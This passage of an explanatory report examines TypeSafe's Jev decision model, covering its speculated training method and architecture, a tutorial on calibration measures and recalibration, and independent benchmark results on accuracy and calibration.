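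Jev's size limits are another clue that it may process each question separately. According to Botmonster Tech, a request can contain 64,000 tokens in total, but the state and the longest question together can contain only 32,000. The lower limit makes sense if each branch holds the state and one question, but it would be odd if the model read all the questions as a single text.

### How TypeSafe trains Jev

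Almeida contrasts Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD) with the two usual ways of rewarding language models: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the output. He says RLCD optimizes for "epistemically honest probabilities".

He gave more of his reasoning to the Chinese outlet Z Finance (2026), in *对话Jev创始人* ("A conversation with Jev's founder"). He thinks RLHF distorts a model's probabilities by teaching it to give only the answers people most want to hear, and that RLVR suits only tests with checkable answers. He also thinks the industry overrates computing power and architecture and underrates task definition and data. He opposes training directly on users' requests because most fall into a few common uses, and the model would fit those at the expense of everything else. He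 concedes that Jev's calibration and reliability clearly need improvement.

TypeSafe keeps the reward and the training data secret, and outsiders don't know the model's size. The company has not released the weights, and there is no model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training, tests and limits.

The little that TypeSafe discloses is ambiguous. Its documentation, as quoted in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study that used Jev to classify police crash reports, says that the probabilities are "optimized against outcomes". For a support ticket, the outcome could be the team that solved the problem, the team that a hired labeller would have chosen, or a larger language model's answer. A model trained on labellers' choices would learn the probability that a labeller says "billing", which could be 0.97 even if the technical team usually fixes such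 problems.

Whether training gives a model accurate probabilities depends partly on the reward. Here is an illustration, though TypeSafe may do something different. Suppose that 80% of tickets like this one belong with billing, and that the model gives billing a probability of $p$. The model draws its answer at random according to its probabilities, and gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a yes-or-no question about billing, its average reward is $0.8p + 0.2(1-p)$. This is highest at $p = 1$, so training pushes the model towards complete certainty, even though billing is wrong for one ticket in five.

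Another possibility is to penalize the squared difference between the probability and what turned out to be true, counting 1 if the ticket belonged with billing and 0 if it didn't. The average of this squared difference is called the Brier score. The average reward is now

$$R(p) = -\left[0.8(1-p)^2 + 0.2p^2\right]$$

| Probability given to billing | Average reward for right answers | Average reward with squared penalty |
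|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | −0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

With the squared penalty, the model does best by giving the true frequency, 0.8. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

Training applies such a measure by adjusting the network's weights after each example or batch of examples. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, another proper scoring rule, which penalizes the model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Cross-entropy pushes each option's score in proportion to the outcome (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others) minus the option's probability. Suppose the scores for billing, technical and account are 5, 3 and 1, and the right team is technical. The pushes are then −0.87, +0.88 and −0.02. A full step would change the scores to 4.13, 3.88 and 0.98, and the probabilities to 0.55, 0.43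 and 0.02. Real training takes far smaller steps over many examples, and adjusting the weights for one ticket also changes the answers to similar tickets.

This calculation doesn't need reinforcement learning. If developers know the right answer, they can work out directly how each score should change, which is ordinary supervised learning. Two of the open models in Tang and Zheng's review, this-that-model-1.0 and JevLite, use both cross-entropy and the Brier score. It is unclear what the reinforcement learning in RLCD adds.

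Zhang (2026), a doctoral student at Fudan University, guesses in *What Is RLCD?* that RLCD extends a method used to train chatbots on human preferences. In that method, developers often build a reward model that scores two replies and converts the scores into a probability that people will prefer the first. This conversion, called the Bradley–Terry model, is a softmax over two options. Zhang suggests that RLCD handles longer lists with a generalization called Plackett–Luce and trains the result for calibration. The idea fits Almeida's past work on human feedback at OpenAI, but Zhang offers it as an outsider.

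Tang and Zheng report that, in a replication outside TypeSafe, training a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) with an RLCD-style objective raised its score on a classification test by about eight points, but larger models without the training still did better. The replication used a guessed reward, so it provides little evidence about TypeSafe's method. The result suggests that some of Jev's performance could come from the size and quality of an underlying network, whatever the reward.

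### The evidence on Jev's architecture

TypeSafe's public statements don't establish whether Jev is a transformer. The company says Jev has a new architecture and isn't an LLM, but both could be true of a transformer. BERT is a transformer that doesn't write text, and developers often call a transformer with a different output stage or pattern of attention a new architecture.

A graphic on TypeSafe's home page may indicate where Jev comes from. It gives GPT and Llama, both transformers, as examples of pre-trained models, and also shows RLHF, RLCD and RLVR. This is consistent with RLCD being a third way to train the same kind of network, but doesn't establish it. The graphic labels BERT models "low intelligence", so TypeSafe presumably wouldn't welcome Rašić's comparison of Jev to a modernized BERT with instructions, reinforcement learning and a much larger network. Rašić calculates that even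 a model 100 times the size of ModernBERT, a recent BERT model, would have only about 40 billion parameters, while he puts leading language models at 2 to 5 trillion.

Hume published the most detailed outside analysis on 17 September, two days after the release. He looked at how response times changed with text length and at what happened when he reordered the questions. He also searched TypeSafe's documentation and earlier research for similar designs, with help from OpenAI's Astra model. He concludes that Jev is a causal transformer adapted for decisions, probably with sparse experts. He calls the whole account "quite speculative", though some parts are more speculative than others.

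Hume considers shared computation and direct probability outputs much better supported than the rest. Tests like his are well suited to checking for shared computation. If Jev processed the state again for every question, adding questions to a long state would require much more work. If it read the questions one after another as a single text, changing their order could change the answers. TypeSafe's documentation also confirms that the questions are isolated and that Jev doesn't generate text, so Hume doesn't have to rely on his own tests for these points.

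Whether the network is a causal transformer is harder to determine from outside, because other designs also allow sharing. Sharing suits a causal transformer well, since nothing that comes after the state can alter the stored results. In an ordinary BERT model, each token draws on all the others, so adding a question would change the results for the state and the model would have to recalculate them. But a developer could build a BERT-like network that processes the state alone and then lets the questions draw on it. A recurrent network could also process the state once and give each question a copy of the resulting memory.

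Response times for states of different lengths are more informative. In a standard transformer, every token draws on all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the text, whereas in a recurrent network it stays constant. In a typical causal transformer whose lists contain 4,096 numbers, the growing part adds only roughly 4% to the rest of the calculation for a state of 2,000 tokens, but 65% for one of 32,000. An outsider would have to detect this growth despite variable network delays and without knowing how many other customers' requests the same machines were handling. In hybrid designs, which keep full attention in only some layers, the work per token would grow more slowly than in a standard transformer.

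Outsiders can learn little about how Jev works from its answers. They see its probabilities but never its scores, and *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* found that Jev returns only two decimal places. From probabilities of 0.87 and 0.12, they can still work out that the scores differ by about 2. But for 0.99 and 0.01, the difference could be anything above about 4.2, because very small probabilities seem to appear as 0.01. Tang and Zheng report that none of 2.4 million answers was zero.

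Hume describes the sparse experts as the least certain part of his account. In this design, also called a mixture of experts, some layers contain many small networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each token. This would explain how Jev could have a low price even though TypeSafe says it isn't small. Hume argues that the design suits decision models so well that it "would be weird" if Jev didn't use it, but this is an argument about what a sensible engineer would do. The price could also be low because Jev is a medium-sized network without experts, or because investors are subsidizing a large one.

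TypeSafe doesn't appear to have responded to Hume publicly. Jev has also changed since he tested it. The model he tested accepted only text, but version 1.14 can mark the position of an object in an image.

The press coverage is more definite than the company about whether Jev is a transformer. In *a16z领投* ("Led by a16z"), an article about TypeSafe's fundraising on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Pan (2026) cites TechCrunch as reporting that Jev uses the transformer architecture but is not a large language model. TechCrunch had interviewed Almeida, so the information may have come from him, but Pan doesn't say so. Pan also describes investors as betting on a "post-LLM era", which could easily give readers the impression that Jev isn't a transformer.

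Almeida said on a podcast by his investor Andreessen Horowitz that Jev is "absolutely a classifier", according to a Chinese translation in Long (2026), *Jev创始人* ("Jev's founder"). He added that it may outperform the narrow models that a professional team would have built for a single task in 2019. The word "classifier" describes Jev's task, so it doesn't establish what kind of network Jev uses.

Tang and Zheng conclude that the papers they reviewed can neither confirm nor refute TypeSafe's claims about the architecture. Given the other evidence, Jev is more likely than not a transformer. Hume and Rašić disagree about which kind of model it resembles, but both kinds are transformers, and TechCrunch also reports second-hand that Jev is one. The open models also show that developers can offer the same service without giving up attention. Jev could still be a hybrid, or something new that TypeSafe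 has kept secret.

It is therefore fair to describe Jev as "not a language model", because it doesn't write text, but there is no good evidence that it is a "non-transformer". Tang and Zheng point out that public evidence can't separate the effect of Jev's architecture from the effects of its size, training data and reward, so no one can yet credit a low error rate to the architecture.

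## What does a calibrated probability promise?

Whatever its architecture, Jev is useful for automation only if software can rely on its probabilities, and TypeSafe says they are calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for every probability $p$ that it gives,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p$$

Here $\hat p$ is the stated probability, and $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. So if Jev is calibrated, its chosen team is correct for 97% of the tickets where it gives that team a probability of 0.97.

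Brom and Weigang (2026) argue in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that the output "billing, 0.97" supports a claim about a group of decisions, but not about any single one. Suppose that a model gives 0.97 both to easy tickets, which it always gets right, and to hard ones, which it gets right 90% of the time. If 70% of the tickets in this group are easy, the model is perfectly calibrated, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. But the correct probability is 1 for each easy ticket and 0.9 for each hard one, so 0.97 is wrong for all of them.

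### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model routes ten tickets and a person then checks its answers (the numbers are invented):

| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar probability, often 15 bins of equal width, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

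$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

$N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average stated probability. With one bin for each row of the table, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16.

Ten answers are far too few to tell whether the model is badly calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated model that gave these same ten probabilities would have an ECE of about 0.17 on average, because the share of correct answers in such small bins rarely matches the stated probability. Brom and Weigang warn that ECE comes out too high when bins hold few answers, and that it depends on how the researcher chooses the bins.

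The Brier score, introduced earlier as the average squared difference between probability and outcome, doesn't need bins:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer at 0.9 adds only 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong answer at 0.8 adds 0.64. The ten answers add up to 1.9, so the Brier score is 0.19. (This version scores only the chosen option. Brom and Weigang add up the squared differences for all the options.)

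If all the answers in a bin have the same stated probability, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The overall share of right answers, $\bar y$, is 0.7 for these ten answers. Resolution measures how well the probabilities separate answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. Higher resolution lowers the score, and a lower score is better. The last part depends only on $\bar y$. The three parts give a score of 0.04 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.19.

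Suppose another model chooses the same ten teams but gives every answer a probability of 0.7. Since 70% of the answers are right, this model is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is 0. But it is useless for deciding which tickets to check, because it gives them all the same number. A weather forecaster could do the same by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days. According to *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a post in the blog series of the machine-learning conference ICLR, papers from around the 1980s already used this kind of example to show that calibration isn't enough.

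The second model has no calibration error but also no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.21, slightly worse than the first model's 0.19. ECE ranks the second model as better.

This difference arises because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule and ECE is not. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected Brier penalty is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest when $p = q$. Giving 0.7 to an answer that has a 0.95 chance of being right therefore raises the expected penalty. ECE doesn't penalize this if the answers given 0.7 are right 70% of the time overall. Google's PAIR research group recommends proper scoring rules because they reward accuracy as well as calibration. But a model can have a better Brier score despite worse calibration, as the first model does here.

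The logarithmic score, the cross-entropy penalty described earlier, is much harsher on confident errors. If a model gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.97, the penalty is $-\ln 0.03$, or 3.5. At a probability of 1.00, the penalty is infinite. Infinite penalties can occur with Jev, whose published probabilities have only two decimals. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) reports that Jev gave the correct option a probability of exactly 0 in 0.4% to 7% of test cases, depending on the dataset. That is hard to reconcile with Rafe and Das's finding, mentioned earlier, that none of 2.4 million answers was zero.

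### Predicting errors and withholding answers

With calibrated probabilities, a user can estimate how many errors to expect, but calibration doesn't remove any of them. In the earlier example of 10,000 tickets at 0.97, about 300 go to the wrong team. If the errors are independent, the number will almost always fall between 250 and 350. The user can predict this before anyone checks a ticket, but can't tell which tickets will be misrouted.

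The prediction is still valuable because it shows when checking is worth the money. Suppose a person's check costs \$1 and a misrouted ticket costs \$20. If $p$ is the probability that the ticket is routed correctly, a check pays for itself when $20(1-p) > 1$, or when $p$ is below 0.95. At 0.97, the program should skip the check. Among 10,000 such tickets, 300 errors would cost \$6,000, while checking every ticket would cost \$10,000. If the model is overconfident and only 90% of these answers are right, the errors would cost \$20,000 and the user should have paid for the checks.

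To lower the error rate, the program has to withhold the doubtful answers and pass those tickets to a person. This is a form of abstention, and Brom and Weigang trace the idea to a rule from 1970. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a paper on abstention in language models, credits work from 2010 with describing the trade-off that it involves. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines the two quantities involved. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The ten tickets give these results:

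| Lowest probability accepted | Answers given | Coverage | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |

A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does, and a smaller area is better. The model that gives every answer a probability of 0.7 can't trade coverage for lower risk, because any threshold accepts either all ten answers or none.

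Coverage and selective risk can also be used to compare language models that decline to answer. In the SimpleQA results described earlier, OpenAI's o4-mini had a coverage of 99% and a selective risk of about 76%. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the figures were 48% and 54%. The newer model's answers were more reliable, but wrong answers fell from 75% to 26% of all questions largely because it answered fewer questions.

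How much a system gains from abstaining depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, which is called discrimination. The ICLR Blogposts article illustrates this with an image classifier that is right half the time. In one version, the model gives half the images a confidence of 0.6 and the rest 0.4. In another, it gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Both versions are perfectly calibrated, but if the user withholds every answer below 0.5, accuracy on the remaining answers rises to 60% in the first and 80% in the second. A badly overconfident model that gives 0.9 and 0.7 where the true figures are 0.8 and 0.2 can also reach 80%, if the user knows to set the threshold at 0.8. Without labelled examples, the user doesn't know this. Because the stated probabilities average 0.8, a user who wants 80% accuracy would accept every answer and get 50%.

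Choosing a reliable threshold is difficult even with labelled examples. The obvious method is to take the lowest threshold at which, say, 95% of the accepted answers in the sample are right, but this tends to pick thresholds that reach 95% by luck. When Brom and Weigang tested this method on Jev and on Laya, one of the open models, it failed to deliver the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn then Test, a procedure that builds in a statistical safety margin, succeeded in all 190 but failed in some of six further tests on new data.

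To claim with 95% confidence that a model's accepted answers are at least 95% accurate, a user needs to label about 59 of them and find no errors. This is because a model with a true accuracy of 95% has about a 5% chance of getting all 59 right. If any of the answers are wrong, the user needs more labels.

Programs that combine several answers need more than calibration, because calibrated answers can contradict each other. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev whether a label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. When the researchers asked about three labels of which exactly one could apply, the probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, a language model, the sum for the pairs was off by 0.293 on average when they read its token probabilities and by 0.122 when it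 wrote the probabilities as text.

### Can one model be calibrated for every user?

*Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) argues that TypeSafe's claim can't hold in general. Calibration depends on both the model and the data. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive different mail. Jev gives both companies the same probability for the same message and question, so that probability may be right for one and wrong for the other.

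The effect can be large. Suppose that Jev gives a probability of 0.8 to 40% of spam messages and to 10% of all other messages. Each company receives 1,000 messages:

| | Half the mail is spam | 5% of the mail is spam |
|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 500 | 50 |
| Spam messages given 0.8 | 200 | 20 |
| Other messages given 0.8 | 50 | 95 |
| Share of spam among messages given 0.8 | 80% | 17% |

The evidence in the messages is equally strong in both columns, since spam is four times as likely as other mail to get 0.8. The second company simply has many more innocent messages that can set off a false alarm. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the general correction, which leaves the evidence alone and replaces the base rate $\pi$ with the new one, $\pi'$:

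$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If the base rate falls from 50% to 5%, divide the odds by 19, which gives 4 to 19, or a probability of about 0.17. The same change turns 0.97 into 0.63. Better training can't remove the need for this correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even the best possible classifier for the original data needs it.

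The calculation assumes that the two companies differ only in their share of spam, and that spam looks the same at both, as does other mail. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift and distinguishes it from covariate shift, in which the mix of messages changes but any given message is as likely to be spam as before. A model that gave the right probability for each message would stay calibrated under covariate shift. Base rates also matter less when the evidence in a message is strong. If a message has a 0.9999 probability of being spam where half the mail is spam, it has a 0.998 probability where 5% is.

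In *PaperScorer* (2026), Konan, Liu and Liu trained models to predict whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper, using equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. Their counts imply that the conference accepted about 31% of submissions. If a model is calibrated on the balanced set, a prediction of 0.8 should therefore be lowered to about 0.65 for ordinary submissions.

Iqbal and colleagues tested how much this matters for Jev in practice by resampling five labelled datasets so that some categories became more common and others rarer. They compared Jev with DeBERTa, a relative of BERT that they had trained on each dataset. Over 50 moderate shifts, Jev's ECE grew significantly more than DeBERTa's on only one dataset, financial sentiment, where the difference was 1.7 percentage points. Averaged over 2,000 shifts, the difference was at most one point on any dataset. Stronger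 shifts hurt calibration more, raising Jev's ECE by 2.4 points and DeBERTa's by 0.4 on questions sorted by type.

These averages are reassuring about typical shifts but less informative for a particular user, who faces one shift rather than the average of 2,000. The drop from 50% to 5% is also severe. Molas's broader point, that a model can be calibrated on one dataset and not on another, holds for Jev even without resampling. Iqbal and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.007 on requests to a digital assistant and 0.279 on hate speech. A pooled figure, such as the 0.028 for Choice questions in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, hides such differences. Language matters too. When Brom and Weigang set a threshold for 95% accuracy on English messages, Jev reached that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language versions.

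### Correcting the probabilities

One reply to Molas is that a user can include the base rate in the state, such as by adding that about 5% of the company's mail is spam. The two companies would then send different inputs and could get different probabilities. But this works only if the model uses the number properly. Molas cites social media posts in which Jev gave a coin a 0.92 chance of landing heads although the prompt described it as fair. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that users should test the method before relying on it.

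Ordinary code can apply the odds formula more reliably, but it needs the base rate implicit in the model's probabilities. Iqbal and colleagues estimated this by averaging Jev's probabilities over a sample of unlabelled examples. They then estimated the new base rates by guessing each category's share, correcting every probability to fit the guess, and averaging the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, repeating until the estimates settled. This needs no labels, but it helped only a little. On the shifted hate-speech data, Jev's ECE fell from 0.271 to 0.254. Adding a correction fitted to labelled examples reduced it to 0.071.

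The standard correction with labels is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found to be the simplest method for neural networks and often the most effective. It divides every score by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The user chooses the $T$ that gives the best score on labelled examples, usually measured by the logarithmic score. In the earlier example, billing, technical and account had scores of 5, 3 and 1 and probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With $T = 2$, the scores become 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 and the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Billing still comes first, so the model's accuracy doesn't change. A temperature above 1 makes an overconfident model's probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes an underconfident model's probabilities more extreme.

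Jev's users never see its scores, but they can get the same result by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) did this for Laya and found that one temperature didn't suit all questions. Choice questions with 11 or more options needed a temperature of 4.2 on top of Laya's own, while those with three to five options needed one below 1. The method also can't correct a probability that the model has rounded to 1.00, because 1 raised to any power is still 1.

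Temperature scaling doesn't solve Molas's spam problem either. On a yes-or-no question, a higher temperature pulls 0.8 towards 0.5 but never below it, and the right answer is 0.17. Molas therefore recommends Platt scaling, which replaces the score $z$ with $az + b$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that temperature scaling is the special case in which $b = 0$, and that the added shift can correct a model that predicts yes too often. For the company with 5% spam, $a = 1$ and $b = -\ln 19 \approx -2.9$ would correct the scores exactly. The user doesn't have to know these values, and can find suitable ones by fitting $a$ and $b$ to labelled examples with a proper scoring rule, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes. Molas thinks a few hundred examples can be enough.

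Recalibration doesn't make the model better at detecting its own errors. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) notes that correcting for a new base rate does not change how well a classifier separates the classes. The messages stay in the same order, but their probabilities are more realistic.

Molas is right that no fixed model can be calibrated for every user without adjustment, but the title of his post goes too far, since he also explains how users can calibrate Jev themselves. Even a model trained on one user's data can become miscalibrated. Iqbal and colleagues describe a bank where one message in ten is a complaint until a service outage raises the share to four in ten. If a classifier had been trained on the bank's own messages from before the outage, its probabilities for complaints would now be too low. Where it gives 0.8, the correct figure would be 0.96.

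Jev is appealing because it works without labels, so needing them removes some of that appeal. A user who has labels could train a classifier instead. In tests by Iqbal and colleagues, DeBERTa overtook Jev after training on between 100 and 250 labelled examples for hate speech, and between 2,500 and 5,000 for home-assistant requests.

### What models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy

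No one outside TypeSafe can examine Jev's training to see whether training it to give honest probabilities would teach it to recognize its own mistakes. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (2026) describes a related experiment on 10 small language models. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever gave the models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and trained each model to predict, before answering, the probability it would give to the correct option. The test questions came from topics that were not in the training set.

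Before training, the models' written estimates of how likely they were to be right had almost no relation to their actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of the difference may come from the method, since the trained estimates came from a readout inside the network instead of written text.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained estimates with the model's consistency, which they calculated from the entropy of its answer probabilities. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 if it puts all of it on one option, right or wrong. A model that gives a wrong option a probability of 0.95 therefore has high consistency and very low accuracy.

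On medical questions, the estimates of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with its consistency but only 0.81 with its accuracy. It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. But when the researchers trained models on arithmetic and tested them on science or medicine, the estimates again followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the estimates reflected consistency instead of accuracy.

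Yax and colleagues suggest that a model has access only to what it has learned, not to the truth, and may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. If so, the consistency of its answers is the best general clue it has to whether they are correct. That clue can fail. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two language models 100 trivia questions and then sampled three more answers to each. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra answers agreed with the wrong one. The same happened in two of the other model's eight errors.

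Yax and colleagues didn't test decision models, and larger models or TypeSafe's secret method might do better. But a decision model's probabilities already show how consistent it is, in Yax and colleagues' sense, so this kind of training might add little on unfamiliar questions. If Jev behaves the same way, its probabilities will be most trustworthy on questions similar to those in its training data. That data is secret, so users can't tell in advance which questions those are.

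## How accurate and well calibrated is Jev in independent tests?

In September 2026, Deußer and colleagues ran Jev 1.13.0 on 37 public datasets for *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, one of the broadest independent tests of the model. The datasets cover more than 200 language varieties, and the tasks include sorting film reviews, routing bank customers' questions, answering exam questions, moderating content and rating summaries. For each dataset, the researchers wrote one question template, tried it on 20 examples and then left it unchanged. They gave Jev no worked examples. The 346,009 requests cost $9.15.

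The researchers put the same requests to two language models that anyone can download, Qwen3.8-27B (27.8 billion parameters) and Gemma-4-E4B (8 billion). They used the option readout described earlier, giving each option a code, such as A or B, and reading off the probability of each code as the next token. All three systems therefore had to answer without working anything out in writing. The table gives the percentage of right answers on nine of the datasets.

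| Dataset | Task | Jev | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | 98.8 | 98.0 | 93.2 |
| IMDB | Is a film review positive or negative? | 96.5 | 96.5 | 95.6 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 91.8 | 81.7 | 67.4 |
| WinoGrande | Which of two nouns fits a sentence? | 91.4 | 76.3 | 61.6 |
| CLINC150 | Routing a request, 151 options | 89.5 | 88.8 | 68.3 |
| Belebele | Reading comprehension, 122 language varieties | 86.7 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
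| Banking77 | Routing a bank customer's question, 77 options | 79.7 | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| ANLI | Does a text support a statement? (deliberately tricky) | 73.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| Emotion | Naming the emotion in a short text | 58.5 | 57.1 | 56.9 |

Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets, lower on 9 and the same on one, using the customary measure for each dataset. On 11 of those 27, the two models' 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. The intervals did overlap on all 9 datasets where Qwen scored higher. Jev scored higher than Gemma on all 37. Because Qwen3.8-27B is only a mid-sized model, these results can't establish Almeida's claim that Jev matches existing language models in general on quick judgements.

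### Where Jev does badly

Jev's accuracy varies widely by language. On Belebele, it answered 97.2% of the English questions correctly but only 37.4% of those in Nigerian Fulfulde, compared with 25% for random guessing. The median over all 122 language varieties was 91.1%, so scores in most widely used languages are much closer to the English score than to the Fulfulde one.

Jev also did poorly on judgements that need expertise or close checking. Its F1 was 0.20 at finding void clauses in a dataset of German consumer contract clauses, 4.9% of which are void under German law. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. When Jev rated chatbot replies for helpfulness, its scores had a correlation of 0.40 with human ratings, compared with 0.89 when it rated how similar two sentences were. Qwen was slightly better than Jev at most such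 ratings.

Some of Jev's failures came from the cut-off the researchers chose. They counted only probabilities above 0.5 as a "yes", and at that threshold Jev raised no false alarms but missed half of the prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack an AI system. It nearly always gave attacks a higher probability than harmless texts, and a lower threshold would have caught more attacks. This dataset has just 116 examples, so the figures are rough.

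Jev did poorly at tasks that take many steps. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores where it had to pick each command from a list, it completed 35% of the tasks, compared with 54.5% for Qwen. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, found that in these failures Jev tended to go straight to places named in the task and skip others it needed to visit. For example, when the task was to put a clean knife in a drawer, Jev carried the dirty knife to the drawer without first going to the sink.

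Yang and colleagues argue that Jev judges well when everything it needs is in the input, and badly when it must first predict something. They tested this with randomly generated games in which two players each choose one of three actions. When the best action depended on what a rational opponent would do, and the action with the highest average payoff was wrong, Jev chose correctly in 33% of games, no better than chance. When the researchers told it the opponent's move, it chose correctly in 98%. When asked in a separate request, Jev predicted the opponent's move with 90% accuracy. In ALFWorld, a program that showed Jev the result of each command raised the share of completed games from 31% to 87%.

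### Calibration on the same datasets

Whether Jev is better calibrated than Qwen in Deußer and colleagues' tests depends on how the datasets are weighted. Pooling all 279,925 Choice answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.028 for Jev, 0.063 for Qwen and 0.208 for Gemma. But 39% of those answers come from one dataset, Belebele, where Jev's ECE is 0.015 and Qwen's is 0.081. If each of the 22 Choice datasets counts equally, the average ECE is 0.061 for Jev and 0.068 for Qwen. Adding the 11 datasets with yes-or-no questions makes the averages nearly equal, at 0.074 for Jev and 0.075 for Qwen.

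The pooled figure is the right one for users whose work has the same mix of tasks as the pool, nearly two-fifths of which is reading comprehension in 122 language varieties. The averages are a better guide for everyone else, and they give little reason to think that TypeSafe's special training makes Jev better calibrated than Qwen on a typical task. But models aren't automatically well calibrated. Gemma gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.94 and was right 73% of the time.

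Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 Choice datasets, and it tended to be more overconfident where it was less accurate (the rank correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.83). On Emotion, its ECE was 0.279. Users therefore can't assume that Jev will give suitably low probabilities on a new task where its accuracy is low.

The results were different for yes-or-no questions, where Jev's probabilities were slightly too low. On eight datasets with one such question per text, it gave "yes" an average probability of 46.5%, but "yes" was the right answer 51.8% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.052, compared with 0.113 for Qwen.

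Jev's probabilities were far too high when the researchers asked about many labels at once. One dataset has 28 possible emotions, and Jev answers a separate Noul question for each. Across all the datasets of this kind, the average probability of "yes" was 0.209, but only 4.1% of the labels applied. At those rates, the probabilities for 28 emotions would add up to about six, when only about one is present. The researchers attribute this to Jev answering each question in isolation, without the information that most labels must be absent. Qwen and Gemma also overpredicted "yes", though Qwen's ECE was 0.119, lower than Jev's 0.168.

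Higher thresholds fix much of this. Deußer and colleagues chose a threshold for each label using 1,000 separate examples, and Jev's F1 at finding unfair clauses in terms of service rose from 0.50 to 0.75. The same procedure didn't help Jev find void German clauses, because it couldn't separate them well from the valid ones. Qwen had a much lower ECE on those clauses, at 0.070 against Jev's 0.264, but it never gave any clause more than a 0.5 chance of being void. Because 95% of the clauses were valid, Qwen could be nearly calibrated without identifying any void ones.

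Jev's probabilities helped identify doubtful answers. When the researchers kept only the half of the answers in which Jev was most confident, its accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3% on Banking77, by 13 points to 86.9% on ANLI, and by 15 points to 73.3% on Emotion. Qwen's most confident half was about as accurate, at 94.5% on Banking77 and 88.0% on ANLI. A support desk could therefore use a program to route half of its tickets automatically with far fewer errors, but on a task like Emotion, more than a quarter of the confident answers would still be wrong.

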